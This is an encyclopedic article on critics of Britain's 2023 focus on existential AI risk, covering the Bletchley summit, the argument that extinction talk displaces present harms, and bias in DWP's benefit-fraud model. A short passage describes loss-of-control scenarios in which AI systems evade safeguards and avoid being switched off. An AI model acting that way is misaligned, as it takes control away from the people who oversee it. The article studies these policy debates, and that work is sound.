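# Criticism of the UK's 2023 focus on existential AI risk

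## What the government did in 2023 and who objected

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain made the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence (AI) a policy priority. It put £100 million into a taskforce that came to specialise in those risks. In November it brought ministers, company heads and researchers from around the world to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Trade unions, digital rights groups, academics and some smaller technology firms objected. Many thought ministers were preparing for a speculative disaster while AI systems were already helping to decide who got a job or a loan. They also thought the companies building the systems had far better access to Downing Street than the people the systems affected.

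### From the March white paper to Bletchley Park

Early in 2023, the government's emphasis was not yet on existential risk. On 29 March, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan presented Parliament with the UK Government's white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and a right to contest decisions, and might later be given a statutory duty to take account of them. Most of the harms the paper gave as examples were everyday ones, such as a credit-scoring tool that offers people different loan terms according to race or gender. It mentioned existential risk as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger, in a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring AI risks.

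The taskforce also began with a different focus. The government announced it in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April. In the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, which announced the funding, Sunak and Donelan talked mainly about growth and better public services. The money was for infrastructure for foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT) and for buying AI for the public sector, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan promised that the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then adopt the technology with confidence.

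The government's tone changed in May. On the 24th Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the leading "frontier labs". Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of all three companies signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Sunak wrote online that the government was looking at it "very carefully". Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, noted that this warning from more than 350 scientists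 and industry leaders fitted badly with the policy of two months before, when the government had explained why it was reluctant to give AI rules the force of law.

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit, and on the 18th the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. According to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, with the kind of delegated authority the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic, and he had agreed to sell personal holdings that might pose a conflict of interest. Safety research was now "a key focus". By 7 September Hogarth had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) gave its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate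 risk at the frontier of AI" and did not mention April's public-service pilots. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers and one practising family doctor.

The purpose of the £100 million shifted in under five months, away from the adoption of AI as far as the announcements show. Neither announcement mentions taking money from an existing programme on bias or workers' rights. Ministers' attention may or may not have moved away from those issues, which is harder to trace than money.

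The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out the summit's terms in September. Most of the time would go to misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and to loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that they did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks" of misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but that these were better dealt with by other international bodies and through each country's domestic policy. In Britain, domestic policy meant the March white paper. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Her point weakens the government's defence of a narrow summit, which depends on the wider risks being dealt with elsewhere.

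In late October the government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* gives Sunak's reasons for publishing them. He spoke of "being honest with people about the risks" and argued that even unlikely dangers deserved attention if they were serious enough. The summit followed on 1 and 2 November.

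Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, on the first day of the summit. Its early paragraphs deal with AI in housing, employment, education and justice. The signatories called fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and several related issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They then warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models, and were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the text.

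The Declaration's agenda for action is narrower than its list of concerns. It covers only frontier AI. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of the most powerful systems, but attached no legal obligation to it. Ministers could therefore cite the early paragraphs as evidence that they had not forgotten present harms, though critics could reply that the agenda promised no action on them. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the Declaration "a landmark agreement". In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute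 described it as an agreement "to continue meeting and discussing AI risks". On the second day, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that took over from the taskforce.

### What the terms mean

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat but added that many experts thought it highly unlikely. For this to happen, AI systems would have to outpace the safeguards against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

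Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale that falls short of extinction. The usual example is a biological attack planned with the help of AI, which also shows how blurred the boundary between catastrophic and existential risk is. An engineered disease could kill millions of people or end civilisation, depending on how it spreads and how societies cope, and the AI model's contribution could be the same in both cases. The white paper puts "AI biosecurity risks" and existential risks in the same phrase.

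Present harms are the damage that AI systems were already doing in 2023, such as biased decisions, wrongful dismissal and intrusive surveillance. One might expect these at least to stand clear of talk about machines escaping control. Yet in a discussion paper for the summit, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, officials suggested that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem". Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and failure at that task is also what people fear in loss of control. The paper gives medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients as a case of misaligned systems already in use. It then sketches a slow route to something worse, in which organisations hand over more and more decisions because software is cheaper or works better than people, until taking control back becomes very difficult. On this account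 the biased algorithm of 2023 and the lost control of some later decade are early and late stages of one problem. (The paper carries a notice that it is not government policy, and its writers acknowledged that experts disagreed sharply about the later stage.)

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, blurred the same distinction for a different purpose. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, she imagined an older man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Michael Frank, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, took this as a diplomatic version of what many critics were saying. The question is effective rhetoric, but it uses "existential" to mean the ruin of one person's prospects rather than the end of humanity's.

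Frontier AI was the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, which in late 2023 meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The term is defined by the technology rather than by the type of harm. A company could use a frontier model to screen job applicants and reject some of them unfairly, which is a present harm. Some tools that concern biosecurity specialists, such as programs that design proteins, do a single job and so are not frontier models, although a frontier model can operate them. The government left room for a few such systems in the summit's scope. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. Infosecurity Magazine traced the expression to an OpenAI paper of July 2023, whereas the government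 said that it had built on definitions from both companies and civil society groups, such as charities and campaigns.

### The people involved

Sunak set the direction, and Donelan was the minister responsible for most of the year (Chloe Smith stood in for her from late April until July). Hogarth ran the taskforce. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chair of a government research agency, was one of two representatives Sunak chose to prepare the summit. He was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Emran Mian was the senior civil servant for digital technologies in Donelan's department. Six days after the summit closed, he and Clifford answered questions from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

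Three organisations coordinated much of the opposition: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over how organisations use data; and Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign. They gathered more than 100 signatories for an open letter on the eve of the summit, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). The two sides overlapped somewhat, since the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the summit's narrow scope but is also listed as a confirmed guest in NEN's *The US, France, Singapore, Italy, Japan and China among nations confirmed*.

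Academic critics included Edwards and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse and labour rights as other possible priorities. Smaller AI firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, also had a commercial grievance. *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* includes the complaint that such firms often pioneer new ideas while their views on regulation "go unheard". The disagreement did not split along left-right lines, and Allan Nixon, a former Downing Street special adviser, also found the summit's scope too narrow.

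### Five objections

These critics were making at least five different complaints, often in the same breath.

- Displacement: attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, and budgets, laws and regulators' work can count for or against it.
- Exclusion: the people whom AI affects had too little part in making the policy. Kate Bell of the TUC told PoliticsHome that unions and civil society had been "denied proper representation" at the summit.
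- Company influence: the frontier labs steered the agenda towards their own interests. The strongest version alleges regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. A milder one comes from Peta Masters, who worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.
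- Effective altruist influence: the agenda came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to AI risk, in some cases because of longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future are a key moral priority.
- Weak evidence: the case for existential risk was too speculative to lead government policy.

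Each criticism could be right or wrong regardless of the others. If regulators had received generous new funding for work on bias, the displacement argument would look weak, but the TUC could still object that it had no seat at Bletchley. The two complaints about influence concern where an idea came from, but an idea promoted by a self-interested company or a committed movement can still be true. These complaints also partly compete as explanations of the same policy, because a company trying to avoid regulation wants different things from a government than a campaigner who fears its products. The complaint about evidence doesn't depend on anyone's motives, since well-meaning ministers can misjudge probabilities.

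Critics of the government's focus did not necessarily doubt the risk of extinction. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) reports the criticism that there was too much focus on frontier AI and, in the same sentence, takes the "extreme risks" of highly advanced AI as given. Kuszynski (2023), writing for a Conservative readership in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, was much harsher. She called the summit's preoccupation with existential risk "a waste of time", though she wanted the government to take other AI risks seriously. City A.M.'s *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, an article about dignity at work, calls the proposed AI Safety Institute "a welcome initiative", provided that it does not replace regulation and that it includes unions.

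## The argument that talk of extinction displaces present harms

Most people who complained in 2023 that extinction was a distraction did so in a sentence or two, then moved on to the harms they cared about. Spelled out, the displacement argument has four steps:

1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Whatever it takes would otherwise have gone to present harms.
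4. Present harms therefore go unaddressed, or at least get less than they would have had.

Attention and money are limited, and by the summer of 2023 extinction was getting a good deal of the attention. It is much harder to know whether present harms would have received that attention otherwise. Instead of a front-page story on extinction, an editor might have run one on biased hiring software, but might equally have run one on mortgage rates.

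The strength of the argument also depends on whether a critic is concerned about public attention, research money or ministers' time. Public attention is fairly elastic, since a person who starts worrying about engineered viruses need not stop worrying about deepfakes. Research money is more limited, because a pound spent on one problem cannot be spent on another, although alarm about AI may persuade funders to increase the total. Ministers' time is more limited still. Britain has one prime minister and one Technology Secretary, and Parliament has room for only so many bills in a year. A survey that finds no displacement among voters therefore does not show whether talk of extinction has taken up time that ministers would otherwise have given to present harms.

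### What the critics said

Meredith Whittaker, a former AI researcher at Google, is president of the Signal Foundation, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app. In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023) days after the extinction statement of May 2023, she said that doomsday predictions overshadowed the work of researchers who had been carefully documenting AI's existing harms and "piling up the receipts". She pointed to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found racial bias in facial recognition more than five years before. She said attention should go to privacy laws that limit the data companies can collect, and to workers organising against the misuse of AI, as American screenwriters and actors were then doing. Later that month she compared the extinction warnings to a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve.

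Aidan Gomez made a similar complaint but wanted attention to go to different harms. Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, one of the smaller AI companies, which sells language models to businesses. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time…'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he thought a takeover by a superintelligent system exceptionally improbable and objected to spending "all of our time" debating it. The "real risks" he named were fake social media accounts that nobody can tell from human ones, and people taking medical advice from chatbots without a doctor's oversight. He suggested that platforms deal with the fake accounts by verifying that users are human. He did not list the growing power of a few AI companies, which was Whittaker's chief worry.

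Two people can thus agree that extinction is a distraction but disagree about what it distracts from. This makes it harder to argue that present harms, as a group, would otherwise have received the attention. Gomez's wording also gives him an easy target, because nobody in government was spending all of their time on extinction. A critic needs to show that the time they did spend on it left someone worse off.

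Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, made the claim about resources most plainly. In October 2023 she said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts both money and legislators' attention. Few critics explained how such a shift comes about. Blake Richards and three co-authors made an attempt that July in the magazine *Noema*. People and institutions have finite attention, they reasoned, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to bunch around one subject. (Their own fear was that AI extinction would crowd out climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They were not thinking of biased algorithms.)

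The most prominent statement of the argument was a *Nature* editorial of June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The title summarises the displacement argument, but the two reasons the editors gave are rather different. They wrote that the spectre of all-powerful AI drives nations to compete, which benefits technology firms, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both are complaints about who gains from extinction talk, and both could be true even if such talk had taken no funding or press coverage from people working on bias.

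A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

### Harris and the word "existential"

In her London speech of 1 November, Kamala Harris made a different argument from the critics', although some commentators heard their complaint in it. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the usual meaning of "existential". She said that cyberattacks and bioweapons made with AI could "endanger the very existence of humanity" and that they demanded global action. She then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". She described an older man who loses his healthcare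 plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy.

Harris said that governments "must manage all these dangers" and that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She disagreed with those who applied the word "existential" to only one end of that spectrum, but she did not say that work on bioweapons takes anything away from the woman or the father in her examples.

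Whittaker had made a similar point in May, in a Fast Company Middle East interview titled *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Geoffrey Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone would say this about harms that fall hardest on black people, women and disabled people.

This is a weak way to compare risks, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the man with the healthcare plan. Extinction is therefore not the smaller loss from anyone's viewpoint, including his. Harris's point about the scope of the word "safety" was stronger, because governments were about to build institutions around that word. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took up the point at Bletchley the next day, asking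 "safety for whom?" and citing Harris's examples (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

A week after the speech, Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, noted that the American AI Safety Institute Harris had announced would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters including algorithmic discrimination. He asked Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, whether the British institute would do the same. Mian said it was "slightly too early in our journey" to give a definitive answer. Harris's argument about the word "safety" bears on displacement because the definition helps determine which harms a safety institute spends its budget on.

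Harris's speech is also modest evidence against the displacement argument. In London, on the day world leaders were gathering to discuss catastrophic risks, she announced that ten philanthropic foundations had initially committed $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters, in a report carried by RNZ (2023), that an American "policy blitz" timed for the summit was not necessarily a bad thing, though the hosts would prefer guests not to leave early. If the summit gave the US government a reason to announce money for present harms that week, the focus on extinction drew attention to those harms.

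### Why not worry about both?

The philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connolly replied to *Nature* in a preprint in July 2023 and in a letter to the journal that October. Price then developed the case alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023). He had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so he was defending a field he had helped to build. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

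Price's main illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after NASA managers dismissed engineers' warnings about rubber seals in the cold. Managers said they were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers' estimates were nearer one in 100. Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill eight billion people. He concludes that someone who wants extinction taken seriously has to show only that it is not wildly improbable, whereas someone who wants it set aside has to be almost certain that it won't happen. He thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain.

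Price answers the complaint about distraction by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. He accepts that "with finite time and money available, choices need to be made", but thinks this favours a joined-up approach, in which the same community and regulators deal with both immediate and distant dangers. Decisions made now about technology may also narrow people's choices later.

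The principle shows that it is unwise to ignore extinction, but it does not settle how much to spend on the risk. It is easy to follow the advice to always "keep an eye on ways that things could go badly wrong", but an international summit and £100 million are a much larger commitment. A critic could accept everything Price writes about icebergs and rubber seals and still think that ministers devoted too much to extinction risk.

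Other writers see no need to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can worsen other existential risks by damaging societies and their politics, even without a rogue superintelligence. If that is right, spending on present harms also gives some protection against the largest ones. This is a reply to the displacement argument, but it also helps the critics, because a government worried about extinction would then have its own reasons to fund the work they wanted.

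### What officials said in reply

Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit for Sunak, told the MPs on Clark's committee that he rejected "the long-term/short-term dichotomy". He said that twelve months was a long time in AI and that he expected very powerful models within the year. He said terrorist misuse and bias, both on the summit's agenda, might matter in 2024. He also described a demonstration that the new institute gave to delegates, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class.

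Clifford's answer settles the question of timing, but the critics' real objection was that extinction, unlike unfair dismissal, was speculative. They would have objected just as much to a prediction that it was imminent. In the same answer, Clifford conceded that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and said there was still fierce international debate over whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues at all.

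Mian's best-known line, that a dichotomy had been "massively oversold", concerns something narrower than displacement. Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, had put it to him that some organisations felt left out of the summit. He replied that reporters had drawn too sharp a line between civil society groups interested in present-day risks and companies or technical bodies interested in existential ones. He said the groups that attended did not fit neatly into those camps, and that companies did plenty of work on bias and transparency. That may well be so, but the displacement argument is about where time and money go, not what people care about, and an official who sincerely cares about bias could still spend the whole autumn on bioweapons.

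Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had written in April 2023 that a corporate race towards "God-like" AI could at worst bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". By September, TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reported, he was promising that the taskforce would put research on near-term risks first. His two examples were the coding tools companies were racing to improve, which would also help people mount cyberattacks, and AI that makes dangerous pathogens easier to design and produce.

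Hogarth's focus on near-term risks partly answers Gomez, who objected to time spent on superintelligent takeover, since a cyberattack written with current software is a different kind of threat. It doesn't answer critics concerned about bias or jobs, because a government team's research on malware doesn't help people whom a screening program has already turned down for work. Hogarth used "near-term" to mean attacks on national security that might come soon, while the critics used it to mean unfairness that had already happened. Both sides could therefore call for near-term risks to come first and want quite different research.

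The published declaration was better received than the interviews. Jack Stilgoe, one of the academic critics, was "pleasantly surprised" by how many kinds of risk it covered, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. But signatories can easily endorse a text that lists many risks, and a critic who argues from limited resources will want to see how the budget is divided among them.

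### Testing the argument on the public

Experiments have tested this argument, at least as it applies to public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. Each experiment had four groups. Three read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits; the control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious their impact would be.

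As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the displacement argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table gives their estimated effects on ratings of those harms, with P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers adjust P values upwards when they test many hypotheses, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69.

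| Study | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 American | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | – |
| May 2024 | 1,500 British, 1,500 American | – | +0.36 (0.37) | −0.42 (0.051) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 American | +0.12 (0.22) | +0.07 (0.71) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six estimates are positive, though only the February one is statistically clear. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more likely to believe in immediate harms too. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, and their figures support this.

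The exception came from the May study, the only one of the three to include British participants. Those who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June study did not reproduce the result, but all of its participants were American, and the article gives no separate figure for the British half of the May sample. One borderline estimate is weak evidence, but it does mean that the flat denial in the paper's title is better supported for Americans than for Britons.

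Hoes was more guarded in the announcement by the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Rating scales also let participants give every risk ten out of ten, whereas a government that gives one bill a place in its programme may have to leave another out. The first two studies did ask participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as if they were people, reasonably concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the contrary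 view that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

Extinction may not hold the public's attention firmly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners have a practical interest in knowing which messages work, so this is not a neutral test of the displacement argument. Even so, a topic that people would rather not think about is unlikely to take up all their attention.

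### Searches, followers and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws much of its evidence from an analysis from late 2023 that looked beyond opinion surveys. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and said they were closer to the side worried about extinction, examined five kinds of evidence and considered none conclusive on its own.

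The most elaborate part used Google search data since January 2022 to estimate how searches on fourteen topics connected with AI's present harms moved with searches about existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the fourteen, including algorithmic bias and the Ada Lovelace Institute, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies) of extra interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype, rose by 0.4, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The calculation assumes that no hidden influence drives several of these trends at once, which the author admitted was unrealistic.

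The other strands are easier to follow:

- On social media, researchers who focus on present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the burst of extinction coverage as before it. Whittaker and Bender were among those whose numbers jumped.
- Grants held up as well. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so August was early to look for damage.
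- In American policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs alongside the most extreme risks.
- Environmental politics offers a parallel of sorts, in that climate change might have been expected to crowd out concern about air pollution or vanishing habitats. The author found this one hard to read, since some conservationists do grumble about exactly that.

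Nearly all of this evidence is about the United States. The main British item is the summit, which the author counted as some evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with societal harms. But the author also suggested that an international meeting naturally takes up dangers that cross borders. Swoboda and colleagues make the same defence and compare the summit to climate conferences, which do not spend their time on habitat loss.

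### What would have happened otherwise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently from the four steps above. They take critics to claim that extinction talk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw anything away from present harms. They find no good evidence that extinction talk causes any of the four, and they consider the arrival of ChatGPT a simpler explanation of the investment boom. They allow that every effect except the hype and investment could draw something away from present harms, but they object that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum". They add that regulating present harms might also reduce existential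 risk, and that a company that frightened the public about the future would probably invite more regulation in the present.

They still concede that there could be "some distraction" in practice. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think that work ineffective and want the effort directed elsewhere. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their examples of governments attending to both kinds of risk come from California and the White House. They have a good case that talk of extinction need not displace attention to present harms, but they give only one sentence to whether it did so in Whitehall in 2023.

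Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has changed his mind about this argument. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), he, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard asked whether AI was as pressing as the continuing pandemic or the imminent threat of nuclear conflict created by the war in Ukraine. When the survey experiments came out in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had thought so for over a year. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him distinguishing the opinions of individuals from the coalitions that lobby governments. He did not think concern about extinction had displaced present harms among the coalitions either, because since Biden's order the campaigners on each side had often benefited from the other's work, though they mostly refused to cooperate. That too is an American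 judgement. The essay goes further and alleges that displacement has happened in the other direction, because Washington's hostility to "AI ethics" has spread to anyone who mentions safety.

Mian told MPs that the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding to the end of the decade. This is a large sum for extreme risks, but it most visibly displaced the April plans for using more AI.

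Critics have stronger evidence that the summit took up ministers' time. Mian said Sunak and Donelan had both given it "a massive amount of time", and the officials who set it up also handled the G7's work on AI. When Clark asked in the same hearing whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, Mian did not yet have the answer. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, had been delivered the day before. It did not include an AI bill, although the committee had recommended a narrowly focused one, and Clark expected no further chance to legislate before 2025.

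Mian's defence was that "the gap has been on the safety side", that existing regulators already had powers over everyday harms, and that the government would reconsider if a regulator reported lacking them. Clifford added that outside frontier models, regulators might need new skills and people more than new powers. Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming. Clifford's point is also hard to reconcile with the idea that work on extinction risk and work on present harms did not compete, since the taskforce had spent the summer recruiting skilled people.

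Critics can reasonably say that the summit took up months that ministers and officials might have spent checking whether regulators were equipped to deal with existing harms. It is harder to argue that talk of extinction kept Britain from passing an AI law, because the government had set out its reluctance to legislate in March, two months before its tone on extinction changed.

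## Bias and automated decisions: what critics said was neglected

If ministers had checked whether regulators could deal with existing harms, they would soon have had to look at the government's own software. In September 2023, The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* gave predicting welfare fraud and analysing convictions for sexual crimes as two examples of AI already in use in Britain. Critics worried that such systems would treat some groups worse than others without good reason, and that the people affected would never find out. The welfare case is well documented. It is also a fair test of whether ministers neglected existing harms, because a government department runs the system and ministers could not leave the problem to a company.

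### Flagging benefit claims for fraud

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, wait about five weeks for their first payment. In the meantime, they can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a repayable advance to cover bills. The department moved these requests online, and fraudsters took advantage. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) says the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first eighteen months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. In 2021–22 the department introduced a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones.

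When someone requests an advance, the model uses the details of the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. If the probability is high, an employee reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. To keep that employee from assuming guilt, DWP mixes in some requests that the model scored as low risk and does not reveal which ones it flagged. DWP describes this process in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

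A model like this can single out a group without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose that fraudsters who invent claimants tend to use newly opened bank accounts. People who have just moved to Britain often have new accounts too, so a model that has learned to associate new accounts with fraud will flag many honest migrants. This example is hypothetical because the department keeps the real inputs secret. Past bias can also enter through the training data. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an algorithm trained on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. If staff had looked harder at some groups than at others, they would have found more of the fraud in those groups, and the model would have learned to flag those groups more often.

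*We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group Foxglove's account of its legal challenge, quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". That is true in a statistical sense, because a model that rated every request as equally suspicious would be useless. The important question is how often the extra suspicion is justified.

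The table shows the department's published figures for April 2024 to March 2025, which give part of the answer. It lists how likely the model was to flag a request from each group, and how likely staff were to refuse a flagged request from that group. The department counts a flag as correct if staff refuse the request. Both likelihoods are relative to a comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

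| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
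| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model's clearest fault was in how it treated people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but the flags for the older group were little more than half as likely to be right. The figure for the over-65s is more startling but less reliable, because they made up only 0.1% of the data.

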